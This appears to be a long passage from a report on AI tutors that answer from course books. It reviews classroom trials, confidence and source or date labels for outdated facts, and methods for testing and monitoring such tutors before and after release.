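A fall of 2.5 SD would put an average student behind about 99% of the class, and a fall of 6 SD is practically impossible. The 15% usage figure covers all courses with the assistant, so use may have been higher in the sections used for these estimates, but it would have to be several times higher for the estimates to be plausible. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a notice for its staff, also states that the findings held for students who had access to the assistant but didn't use it.

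Something else must therefore explain most of the difference. Instructors who had the assistant may have run their courses differently, or students may have taken its presence as permission to use ChatGPT. The difference could also be due to chance, because the university randomised 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students, and a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. Across all the courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents didn't go to college as for other students. That gap would be serious if real, but the same doubts apply to it.

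Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported at best. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The wider launch is on hold.

The records of how students used the assistant are easier to trust. About 40% of the students who tried it had only one session. Of all student requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors could switch the assistant from giving answers to guiding students towards them, but only two had that setting on at the end of the term.

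Students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked the instructor fewer questions. This would matter for a course with an ageing text even if it didn't affect grades. An instructor who is asked about ARC-AGI-2 can correct the 3% figure and update the text, but doesn't get that chance if the student asks the tutor instead.

Other trials found neither harm nor benefit. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long randomised experiment with about 450 undergraduates, taught in person or online. A RAG tutor had no statistically significant effect on their interest, self-efficacy, engagement or achievement. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports the same result for an introductory marketing course, where students who used the tutor more often did no better. The two descriptions are so similar that they may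 concern the same trial. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to Khan Academy's assistant Khanmigo gave school pupils no benefit beyond that of practising on Khan Academy alone.

### Telling students how to use the tutor

If access alone does little, how students use a tutor may matter more. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested this in a required econometrics course at a Chilean university. Every student could use a version of ChatGPT set up with lecture notes, problem sets and exams from ten earlier semesters. Before the midterm, a random third received three emails encouraging them to try it.

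Before the final exam, half of the students, chosen at random, received three emails recommending that they work through problems with it step by step, have it write practice questions and give feedback, and verify its answers. The table compares students who were sent each set of emails with those who weren't.

| Outcome | Encouragement (303 students) | Guidance (289 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant at least once | +11 points, from 51% | +11 points, from 49% |
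| Number of uses | +1.2, from 1.8 | +1.2, from 2.9 |
| Usefulness rating, 0 to 10 | +0.5, not significant | +1.4, from 3.9 |
| Exam grade | +0.05 SD, not significant | +0.22 SD |
| Passed the exam | Not reported | +12.8 points, from 65% |

The guidance result is encouraging, particularly because sending three emails costs almost nothing. The business students, whose exam had two parts, improved on the questions that required a written answer, but their multiple-choice scores barely changed. This pattern fits the emails' advice to reason step by step.

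The difference between guidance and encouragement is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Based on the standard error Gallegos reports, the 95% confidence interval for encouragement is about −0.17 to 0.28 SD, which includes the 0.22 SD estimated for guidance. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, which may have made them more willing to act on any advice. The emails may also have improved their study habits in general, with or without the assistant.

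For a course with an outdated text, the most relevant part of the guidance is the advice to verify answers. But Gallegos tested the emails only as a package, and the exam didn't measure whether students caught mistakes. Students who received the guidance rated the course readings 0.33 points less helpful on a five-point scale, so they may have read less, and students who stop opening the book are less likely to see when it was written.

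A different experiment found no such trade-off. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. To the researchers' surprise, students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. This is a good reason to let students use a tutor before they have read the chapter, at least while the chapter is correct.

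*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which college students did better with an AI tutor designed for the purpose than in a class built around active learning. This tutor had far more teaching design behind it than the Maryland assistant, which most instructors left on its default setting.

Part of that design is deciding what learners practise. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial in which close to 800 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month Python course. All used the same AI tutor, which avoided giving away answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and the other half got problems whose difficulty the system kept adjusting to how each student was doing.

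AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that the students with adjusted problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam taken without AI. Beginners gained the most. The improvement came almost entirely from students spending more time on task and making more attempts, not from completing more problems. The researchers equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling, though the tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, conceded that this was "not a perfect estimate".

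Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether the tutor helped. It does suggest that a builder can improve learning without changing the explanations. But a better sequence of problems won't correct the text the problems are based on, and a handwritten exam can't show whether a student's code runs on the current version of a library.

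## Telling learners how sure the tutor is

Many learners in Li's statistics study accepted wrong replies because nothing prompted them to check. A tutor can do so by showing how far to trust each answer. There are several ways to show this, and each needs different information to be accurate.

| Signal | Example | What the tutor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "This tutor can make mistakes" | Nothing about the particular answer |
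| Hedged wording | "I'm not certain, but I think it's 3%" | That this answer is less reliable than others |
| Numerical confidence | "I'm 80% sure" | How often answers marked 80% turn out to be right |
| Source label | "From the course book" or "Not from the course book" | Whether a passage supports each claim |
| Date label | "The book says this as of May 2025" | When the author wrote or last checked the statement |
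| Validity note | "This record had been beaten by December 2025" | What has changed since then |

A validity note takes the most work because somebody has to maintain the record it is based on, while a disclaimer takes none because it is true of every tutor.

### Why a signal must separate wrong answers from right ones

Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and puts a warning on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

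| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 | About 5% |

A learner who has time to check only some answers now knows where to start. In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, h the share of wrong answers with a flag, and f the share of right answers with one, then

P(wrong, given a flag) = h·e / (h·e + f·(1 − e)).

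If the tutor hedges every answer, h and f are both 1 and the formula gives e, which is 10%. The learner gains no information from the hedges, except perhaps that the tutor can be wrong. Flagging a random half of the answers also gives 10%.

Hedging every answer can still change what learners do. In an invented example, a tutor gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and learners can't tell which are which. If they accept 90% of unhedged answers and 70% of hedged ones, hedging everything cuts the wrong answers they accept from 90 to 70 and the right ones from 810 to 630. They lose nine right answers for each wrong one they avoid. If the tutor instead flagged 150 answers, 60 of them wrong, and learners accepted all the others, they would avoid 60 wrong answers and lose 90 right ones, or 1.5 right answers for each wrong one.

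### Warnings that never change

Li and colleagues tested constant hedging in their 2026 follow-up, a quasi-experiment with learners of science and technology subjects. The hedging led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. One possible reason, suggested by the invented example, is that learners discounted good answers along with bad ones. The researchers conclude that designers should make the signal more credible and keep learners engaged even when they turn away from the chatbot.

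The researchers also tried shortening the replies. Learners then caught more of the errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they didn't consult other resources more often. A short reply makes a faulty inference easier to see, but it would do little to help learners catch an outdated benchmark score, because a claim like "the best score is 3%" contains no inference.

Two other studies give reasons to keep replies short. In one, described by UC Irvine (2025), people had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed understanding in their next message after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter. They showed renewed confusion after 20.8% of the shortest and 30.1% of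 the longest. Length may not be the cause, since harder questions may have drawn longer replies.

The best classroom evidence on disclaimers comes from an experiment that a team from Saarland University in Germany ran at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) describes how 252 pupils aged 12 to 13 practised systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. A randomly chosen minority saw a pop-up three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a pop-up that only asked them to read his messages carefully.

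Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per problem-solving step, compared with 0.75 for the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. The researchers didn't report test scores because cancelled classes had kept many pupils from taking the final test.

Maddox's hints followed fixed rules, with no language model involved, and were never wrong. The experiment therefore shows how pupils react to a warning, but it can't show whether a warning helps them catch errors. Asking for another hint is also not the same as checking the first one. The researchers suggest that pupils may have doubted the hints and wanted clarification, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty.

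Adults may not react to a disclaimer. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 508 people judged a chatbot that explained nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found it or how credible its information seemed. Their prior attitudes mattered more. The two results don't conflict, because this experiment measured opinions and the Tokyo one measured behaviour, but neither gives a builder much reason to rely on a disclaimer.

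### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A numerical confidence may be useful because it can differ from answer to answer. It should be calibrated, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time, and it should also discriminate, so that right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. A tutor that is right 90% of the time and marks every answer "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help the learner decide which answers to check.

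The Brier score rewards both. For n answers with stated probabilities pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

B = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. Always saying 90% scores 0.090 for that tutor. If it instead said 60% on the flagged answers of the first example and 95% on the rest, it would score about 0.074.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models in this way on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for an exact word from a book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and admitting to 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had the internet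 and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although Google had released it more recently than several better-calibrated models. A builder who picks a small, cheap model for a tutor therefore can't assume that it inherits the calibration of its larger sibling.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test that is closer to a tutor's work because the answers were in documents. Models searched a folder of invented financial papers for the answers to 41 questions, three times each, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table flags every answer with confidence below 90. It uses the results from the full folder, which also held irrelevant documents.

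| Model and stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, below 90 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| Fable 5, 90 or above | 81 | 9 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, below 90 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 90 or above | 118 | 22 | 19% |

The flag would catch 14 of Fable 5's 23 wrong answers, but it would also flag 23 of that model's 95 right ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would catch only 4 of 26 wrong answers. When the folder contained only the necessary documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. A builder could show "83%" wherever the model reports 98. That would fix the calibration, but every answer would still carry almost the same label.

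The size of these gaps is uncertain. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of how the model wrote a date or an amount. Across six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

Harder questions produce larger gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It gave 62% on average and resolved about 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Its estimates still carried some information, because it tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it resolved.

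Calibration on difficult questions has improved. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions, measures the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. At launch the gap was above 80 percentage points. The most accurate model now scores 54.8% with a gap of 39 points, and the runner-up scores 46.5% with a gap of 20. A tutor builder might reasonably prefer the runner-up because its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

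It also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after solving a problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested both. On logic problems, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 34 points before solving to 47 after, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. On simple factual questions, the gaps were smaller and changed less. Small models may give no usable signal at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

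### Confidence that comes from the passage

Retrieved passages are another source of false confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models passages from Wikipedia and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 40 points. Right answers had a higher rating than wrong ones between 55% and 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

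The researchers then chose which passages two of the models received. Adding two passages that supported a wrong answer left the models' average confidence about the same, even though more of their answers were wrong. Adding irrelevant passages raised their average confidence. So a tutor that retrieves five loosely related pages about ARC-AGI-2 for a question on ARC-AGI-3 may sound surer because of those pages.

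Wording follows the same pattern. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) rated wrong answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), using questions the models could answer correctly without any passages. The ratings averaged about 1.6 points higher when the models were given three false passages than when they were given ordinary Wikipedia passages, some of which were incomplete. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers in the Wikipedia condition averaged at most about 0.4. So the models' wrong answers were mostly hedged when the evidence was inadequate and definite when it was false. One person assigned the ratings, but the difference is large.

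An outdated passage belongs with the false ones because it gives a clear and complete answer. Some confidence methods would even give it a high score. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first selects passages likely to come from the right source, then estimates how consistent the answer is with them. This can catch an answer that misstates its passage, but it would pass the 3% claim, as EduGuard's checker would.

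Let s be the chance that the passage supports the answer and v the chance that the passage still holds. Leaving aside unsupported answers that happen to be right,

P(answer is right) ≈ s · v.

For the definition of a benchmark, s might be 0.98 and v 0.99, so their product is 0.97. For the 3% score, s is also 0.98, but in December 2026 v is practically 0, and so is the product. Showing s as the tutor's confidence amounts to setting v to 1 for every sentence in the book.

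That assumption can make a flag that works well in a stable subject nearly useless in a fast-moving one. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, but that 80 of them repeat outdated passages and 20 misread correct ones. A flag based on agreement with the passage catches 60% of the misreadings and none of the outdated claims, and it also flags 10% of the right answers. Of the 102 flagged answers, 12 are wrong, or 12%. Of the 898 unflagged answers, 88 are wrong, or 10%. A learner who checks only flagged answers would therefore find errors at nearly the same rate as one who checks answers at random.

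Comparing the tutor's answer with one from the model's memory would sometimes reveal that the field has changed since the book was written. Setiawan's models abstained when the two answers conflicted, so they withheld many good answers. Flagging the conflict would do less harm because the learner would still see the answer. A flag can't help, though, when the model's memory is no newer than the book.

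### How people read hedges, sources and explanations

Even a good signal works only if learners act on it. In the study that UC Irvine describes, people were less confident in an answer when its explanation expressed low confidence than when it expressed medium confidence, with a similar difference between medium and high. Responding to wording in this way helps learners if the wording reflects how often the model is right, but misleads them if the model sounds certain because an old page is clear.

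*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were chosen at random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. If a tutor's claim is outdated, though, the cited page will still support it, so checking may increase trust.

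Explanations from the model can make people less likely to detect errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found this when it compared three aids for judging data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, selected passages, and explanations written by a language model. The explanations did allow quick judgements. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations of where an answer came from, how well facts supported it and how much of the question it covered. These did help people choose the better of two answers, though clarity and prior knowledge also influenced their choices, and a learner normally gets only one answer rather than two to compare.

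Lower trust doesn't always lead to more checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer with evidence from research papers. It lowered 26 researchers' trust compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much as before. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated display hindered them. Similarly, the eight students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, because it was always available and they didn't have to fear being judged. A builder who measures only whether a label lowers trust could therefore wrongly conclude that learners have changed how they study.

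Some students say they do check a chatbot's answers. In *Epistemic Cognition and Uncertainty Navigation with a Domain-Specific AI Chatbot*, Li, Zhao and colleagues interviewed twelve students who had used a chatbot in a cloud computing course. The students said they looked elsewhere when an answer was vague or conflicted with other sources. They gave these accounts after the course, and nobody counted the errors they missed. An outdated answer that is precise and matches the lecture notes would also give them neither reason to check.

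### What source labels and date labels can reveal

A source label shows learners whether a claim came from the course. It can identify claims that the model extrapolated or recalled from its training, provided that a program checks each claim against the passages rather than letting the model label its own. It can't show whether the book itself is out of date. Here is what each signal would show for a definition that is still right and for the outdated score.

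| Signal | Definition of a benchmark | Best score of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "Can make mistakes" | "Can make mistakes" |
| Confidence from agreement with the passage | High | High |
| Source label | "From the course book" | "From the course book" |
| Date on every answer | "As of May 2025" | "As of May 2025" |
| Date only on statements that can expire | None | "As of May 2025" |
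| Validity note | None | "Beaten by December 2025" |

Putting a date on every answer is as uninformative as hedging every answer, because the whole book has the same date. A date becomes informative if the author first sorts the statements by how they age, so that the tutor can date only the answers that rest on statements that can expire. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 80 were outdated claims and 20 were misreadings. If 300 of the answers rest on statements that can expire, including all 80 outdated claims and, say, 6 of the misreadings, then 86 of the 300 dated answers would be wrong, or 29%, compared with 14 of the 700 undated ones, or 2%. The tutor can add these dates without estimating its own confidence.

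A date label still leaves the learner to find out what has changed. Large models also struggled with this when Ahmed and colleagues gave them only dates, and they did far better with an explicit end of validity. The label should link to a web page where the learner can check, such as ARC Prize's results table. The tutor should use a date label for statements that may have changed since the last check. If the validity record already lists a replacement, the tutor should instead give the new figure and mention the old one only as history.

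A label that names a human checker also needs a date. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes university study materials that disclose that an AI wrote them and a named expert checked them. The paper argues that such a label can prompt scrutiny instead of replacing it. But the expert checks the materials against the course documents, so a faithful copy of an outdated page could pass. "Checked against current results on November 20, 2026" is a stronger claim than "checked by the lecturer", and it requires more work from the lecturer.

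Source labels can also put learners off a correct answer. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), pupils preparing for important exams wanted tags such as "junior-high method". One pupil stopped reading when a solution used something from high school. A learner who sees "not from the course book" beside the new ARC-AGI-2 score may decide that only the book's 3% matters for the exam. The course author can prevent this by adding the new score as an official correction, which the tutor can label as course material.

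No study found so far has tested date labels on learners, or a label that separates the book's claims from the model's own. The pupils' wish for curriculum tags shows demand for a label but doesn't test its effect. The experiments with adults used general questions or documents with no expired facts. A trial could test both labels by mixing outdated and current statements and counting how often learners check each kind. If a date label made them check both kinds equally often, it would be working only as a general disclaimer.

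## Testing a tutor before release and monitoring it afterwards

A tutor with date labels, a validity record and a citation checker can still give the wrong answer about a fact that has changed. The builder can find out whether it does only by asking the tutor about changed facts. Published evaluations of course tutors have mostly measured other things.

### What published evaluations measured

Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, describe a tutor built into Moodle, a platform universities use to run courses. They scored its answers with RAGAS, which uses a language model as a judge. Faithfulness was 0.92 in the tutor's mode for quick factual answers and 0.97 with the best settings for technical subjects. In a separate study, 18 people, most of them students, tried the tutor on material such as machine learning notes and rated its resistance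 to hallucinations 4.44 out of 5, though this rating shows only how reliable the tutor seemed to them.

The faithfulness score can't reveal whether such notes are out of date. As *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains, RAGAS calculates

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the answer.

A tutor that makes four claims about ARC-AGI-2, all taken from the imaginary textbook, scores 4/4 on faithfulness even if one of them is the outdated 3%. If it gave the correct 95.8% instead, it would score 3/4, and the correct figure would also count against it with EduGuard's checker. A builder who compares these two versions of the tutor on faithfulness will therefore choose the one that repeats the old figure.

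Another program, DeepEval, gives credit for every claim that doesn't contradict the passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on this measure. A version with no passages scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict.

CourseChat, the campus tutor described in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, went through more varied tests. Twelve automatic probes checked its answers for expected keywords and citations, and the model in use passed all twelve. The developers also audited ten requests to the live tutor. The textbooks supported three of the answers, partly supported one and contradicted two. In the other four cases, the search missed passages that were in the collection. Every citation still led to a real source. The developers picked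 the ten requests as diagnostics, so 3 out of 10 isn't an estimate of the tutor's accuracy, but the audit shows that passing the probes was weak evidence that the tutor worked well. Instructors have not yet rated the answers.

An older evaluation, *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024), used human judges to test a ChatGPT-based version of Georgia Tech's teaching assistant. Four students wrote 150 questions about an AI course, deliberately including some that couldn't be answered from the course documents. Jill Watson passed 76.7% of them, compared with 31.3% for OpenAI's own assistant service working from documents. The paper's percentages imply 35 failures, and the judges considered two of these harmful, meaning that the answer could mislead a student to their detriment.

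The reference answers were text from the course documents, or "I don't know" for the unanswerable questions, so an answer that repeated an outdated passage would have passed. The prompt included the current date, which helped with questions such as which assignments were due that week. But the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could rarely determine from a date alone whether a document still applied.

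Georgia Tech reported in September 2025 that Jill Watson's accuracy on artificial test sets ranged from 75% to 97%, depending on the source of the content. In a controlled experiment, 66% of students with access to Jill Watson got an A, compared with 62% of those without. The university didn't say in its account whether chance could explain the difference. Neither that account nor the evaluations of the Moodle tutor and CourseChat describe a test on outdated content.

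Student satisfaction also can't show whether a tutor's material is current. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025) used surveys and 3,869 logged interactions to evaluate a tutor in an AI programming course with 472 students. The students' opinion of the tutor improved over time, especially among frequent users, but students can come to like a tutor even if it teaches them an outdated interface.

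People can rate a tool more highly without learning more from it. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to study cell division with one of three tools that drew on the same biology textbook. People found a text-only chat more engaging and easier to use than a search tool, but scored slightly lower after using it (6.55 out of 10, compared with 6.77). That difference wasn't statistically significant. People who used a chat that also showed images scored 7.24, significantly higher than the text-only group, although seven of the ten test questions involved visuals, which probably favoured that chat.

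### Four sets of questions

A test for a tutor in a fast-moving field needs a separately scored set of questions for each condition of the text.

| Set | Where the questions come from | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Definitions, proofs and recently checked facts | The right answer, with a page that supports it |
| Outdated | Statements that the validity record lists as replaced | The current answer, or the old one clearly marked as old with a pointer to a newer source |
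| Uncovered | Developments since the book, and topics it never included | An admission that the book doesn't cover it, with a pointer or a correct answer labelled as coming from elsewhere |
| Partly covered | Comparisons between something in the book and something missing from it | The covered part, plus an admission of the gap or a correct, labelled addition |

The author can write the outdated set from the validity record, because each replaced statement can be turned into a question. The record will miss changes the author hasn't noticed, so someone else who follows the field should also read the chapter and add questions wherever a statement looks outdated.

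The questions whose answers are still current test for overcorrection. A tutor that refuses anything older than a year would do well on the outdated questions but fail on those with stable answers, such as the definition of a benchmark.

### With the book, without it, and against today's facts

To help locate faults, the tester puts each question first to the complete tutor and then to the same model without any passages. For the second run, the tester has to remove the instruction to answer only from the text. Otherwise the model may decline to answer nearly every question, as the course adviser Syllabot did when it had no syllabuses.

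| Without the book | With the book | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The book does no harm here | Keep the question for later retests |
| Right | Wrong | A passage overrode the model's memory | Read the passage, then correct or retire it |
| Wrong | Right | The book supplies what the model lacks | Check this passage first when the field changes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither source has the answer, or the tutor ignored it | Add a correction, or repair the search |

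Ahmed and colleagues' poisoning rate measures the failure in the second row. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) measures the opposite outcome, which is how often a system stays right when its memory is correct and the retrieved passage misleads. Its overall score averages the points from the scoring rule for abstention, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. A tutor with 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 abstentions scores 0.65. One with 78 right, 2 wrong and 20 abstentions scores 0.76, although plain accuracy would rank it lower. On questions the text doesn't cover, a tester should count an admitted gap as right, since those questions test whether the tutor admits the gap.

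The person marking the answers needs to know the state of the field on the day of the test and have an answer key with a date and source for each entry. A model can help with the marking only if it also has the key. Without it, a judge model trained in early 2026 might mark the correct answer of 95.8% as an error, and one given only the book certainly would.

It helps to mark each answer separately for faithfulness to the text and for correctness. A faithful but wrong answer suggests a problem in the text, so changing the model is unlikely to fix it. If an answer is both wrong and unfaithful, the text may be fine and the model or the prompt at fault. A correct but unfaithful answer probably came from the model's memory and should be labelled as such for the learner.

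A second person should mark a sample independently. Jill Watson's judges reached a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If markers disagree on a question about the "best score", the question itself may be ambiguous.

### Conversations and a learner who objects

Learners rarely stop at one question. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten open models and GPT-5 mini handled 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In its headline result, harm rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations.

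Harm here means mainly damage to learning. For example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. If the tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out the solution, it counts as unsafe even though its answer is correct, because it leaves the student nothing to work out. Hazra and colleagues sort such behaviour into 11 categories, and the rise from 17.7% to 77.8% is for only one of them, the relationship between learner and tutor. This category covers excessive trust in the AI's authority, loss of the learner's independence, and emotional attachment. GPT-5 mini's average in it rose from about 15% to about 91%.

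Across all categories, harm rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. Informational harm, which includes false and misleading explanations, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The researchers wrote the conversations so that the student pressed harder with each turn, for instance by first asking for an explanation and later demanding the answer. Some of the change must come from this pressure and from the questions being different from the single ones. Three language models decided by majority vote what was harmful. The study is good evidence that a tutor can pass on single questions and fail under pressure, but it gives no evidence that tutors state more falsehoods as a conversation goes on, and it didn't involve an outdated text.

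The most useful conversation to test with a textbook-grounded tutor is one in which the learner claims the book is out of date. The claim should be true in half of these conversations and false in the rest.

| Learner's move | Pass if the book is outdated | Pass if the book is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question | Gives the current answer, or the book's answer with its date | Gives the book's answer |
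| Objects without evidence | Checks the validity record and an approved source, then reports the change | Makes the same check and keeps its answer |
| Names a source that disagrees | Checks the source and corrects any remaining error | Checks the source and explains why the answer stands |
| Asks again later in other words | Repeats the corrected answer | Repeats the original answer |

The test needs the right-hand column to catch a tutor that gives in to everybody, and the middle column to catch one that never changes its mind. The replies have to contain the correction itself, not just praise for the objection.

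Jill Watson handled an objection well in a real course. It told a student that the "RPM" in a project's name stood for Resource Planning and Management. When the student said it didn't, the assistant corrected this to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of visual puzzle. But the course material supported the student's objection. An outdated book would support the tutor's mistake, so this recovery doesn't predict how the tutor will respond when a student objects to something outdated.

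### How many questions are enough

A single overall score can hide a complete failure. Suppose 5% of learners' questions meet outdated passages, and the tutor gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Then

overall accuracy = 0.95 · 100% + 0.05 · 0% = 95%.

A builder might well release a tutor with that score. A small random test may contain no outdated questions. If 5% of questions are outdated, the chance that 20 random questions include none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 12 questions, the same number as CourseChat's probes, it is 54%.

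Even a perfect result on the outdated set leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A tutor that answers 100 questions without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, it has to pass about 300 questions in a row. If it fails one, the tester needs about 470 questions in total for the same assurance. By the same reasoning, Jill Watson's two harmful answers out of 150 are consistent with a true rate of about 4%.

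Asking 10 questions 30 times each doesn't amount to 300 trials. Repetition is useful for measuring how much the tutor's answers vary, but it doesn't test the statements that the tester left out. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. The tutor may fail more often when learners phrase things differently from the course author.

Four sets of 300 questions, each asked with and without the book, would produce 2,400 answers. At two minutes per answer, marking them would take 80 hours, which is too much for most courses. The outdated set can be smaller because it doesn't have to be a sample. If the list of statements in the book that can expire has 150 entries, the tester can ask about every one. Marking those answers takes five hours, or ten if the questions are asked both with and without the book. The other sets can use smaller samples if the builder accepts a wider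 margin of error.

### Watching the tutor in use

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain why tests before release aren't enough. Test environments are controlled, models can answer the same input in different ways, and real use brings situations that nobody planned for. They list six kinds of monitoring, including checks that the system continues to work as intended. For a tutor with an ageing book, the builder has to check that the answers are still correct, because they may become wrong as the field moves even if the search and the model behave exactly as they did on the first day.

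Logs of unanswered questions are the easiest place to start, but treating every question as a gap in the text can lead an author to write a lot of unnecessary material. When CourseChat's developers replayed 400 conversation turns from five courses, the search found no qualifying passage for 93 of them. Twelve were questions outside the selected module, which the tutor was meant to refuse, and 15 were quiz follow-ups whose wording caused the search to fail. The other 66 covered 24 topics. The developers searched for those topics again using clearer terms and found material on 19. The remaining five might be missing from the course or badly indexed.

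The author can also use the log of unanswered questions to spot changes in the field before hearing of them elsewhere. Ten questions in a week about ARC-AGI-3, for example, suggest that the chapter on benchmarks needs attention. But outdated passages don't appear in this log, because the tutor can still answer from them. The program should therefore also record which passages each answer used, so that the author can first check the time-sensitive statements that learners meet most often.

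### Retesting when the field changes

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England updated in January 2026, says suppliers should test new versions and new models before release. A tutor needs this retest because a new model may differ in how much it relies on the book rather than its training. But the field can change while the tutor stays the same, so the course team needs its own triggers for retesting: a major model release, a vendor's deprecation notice, a new version of a library used in the course, or a new edition of a benchmark.

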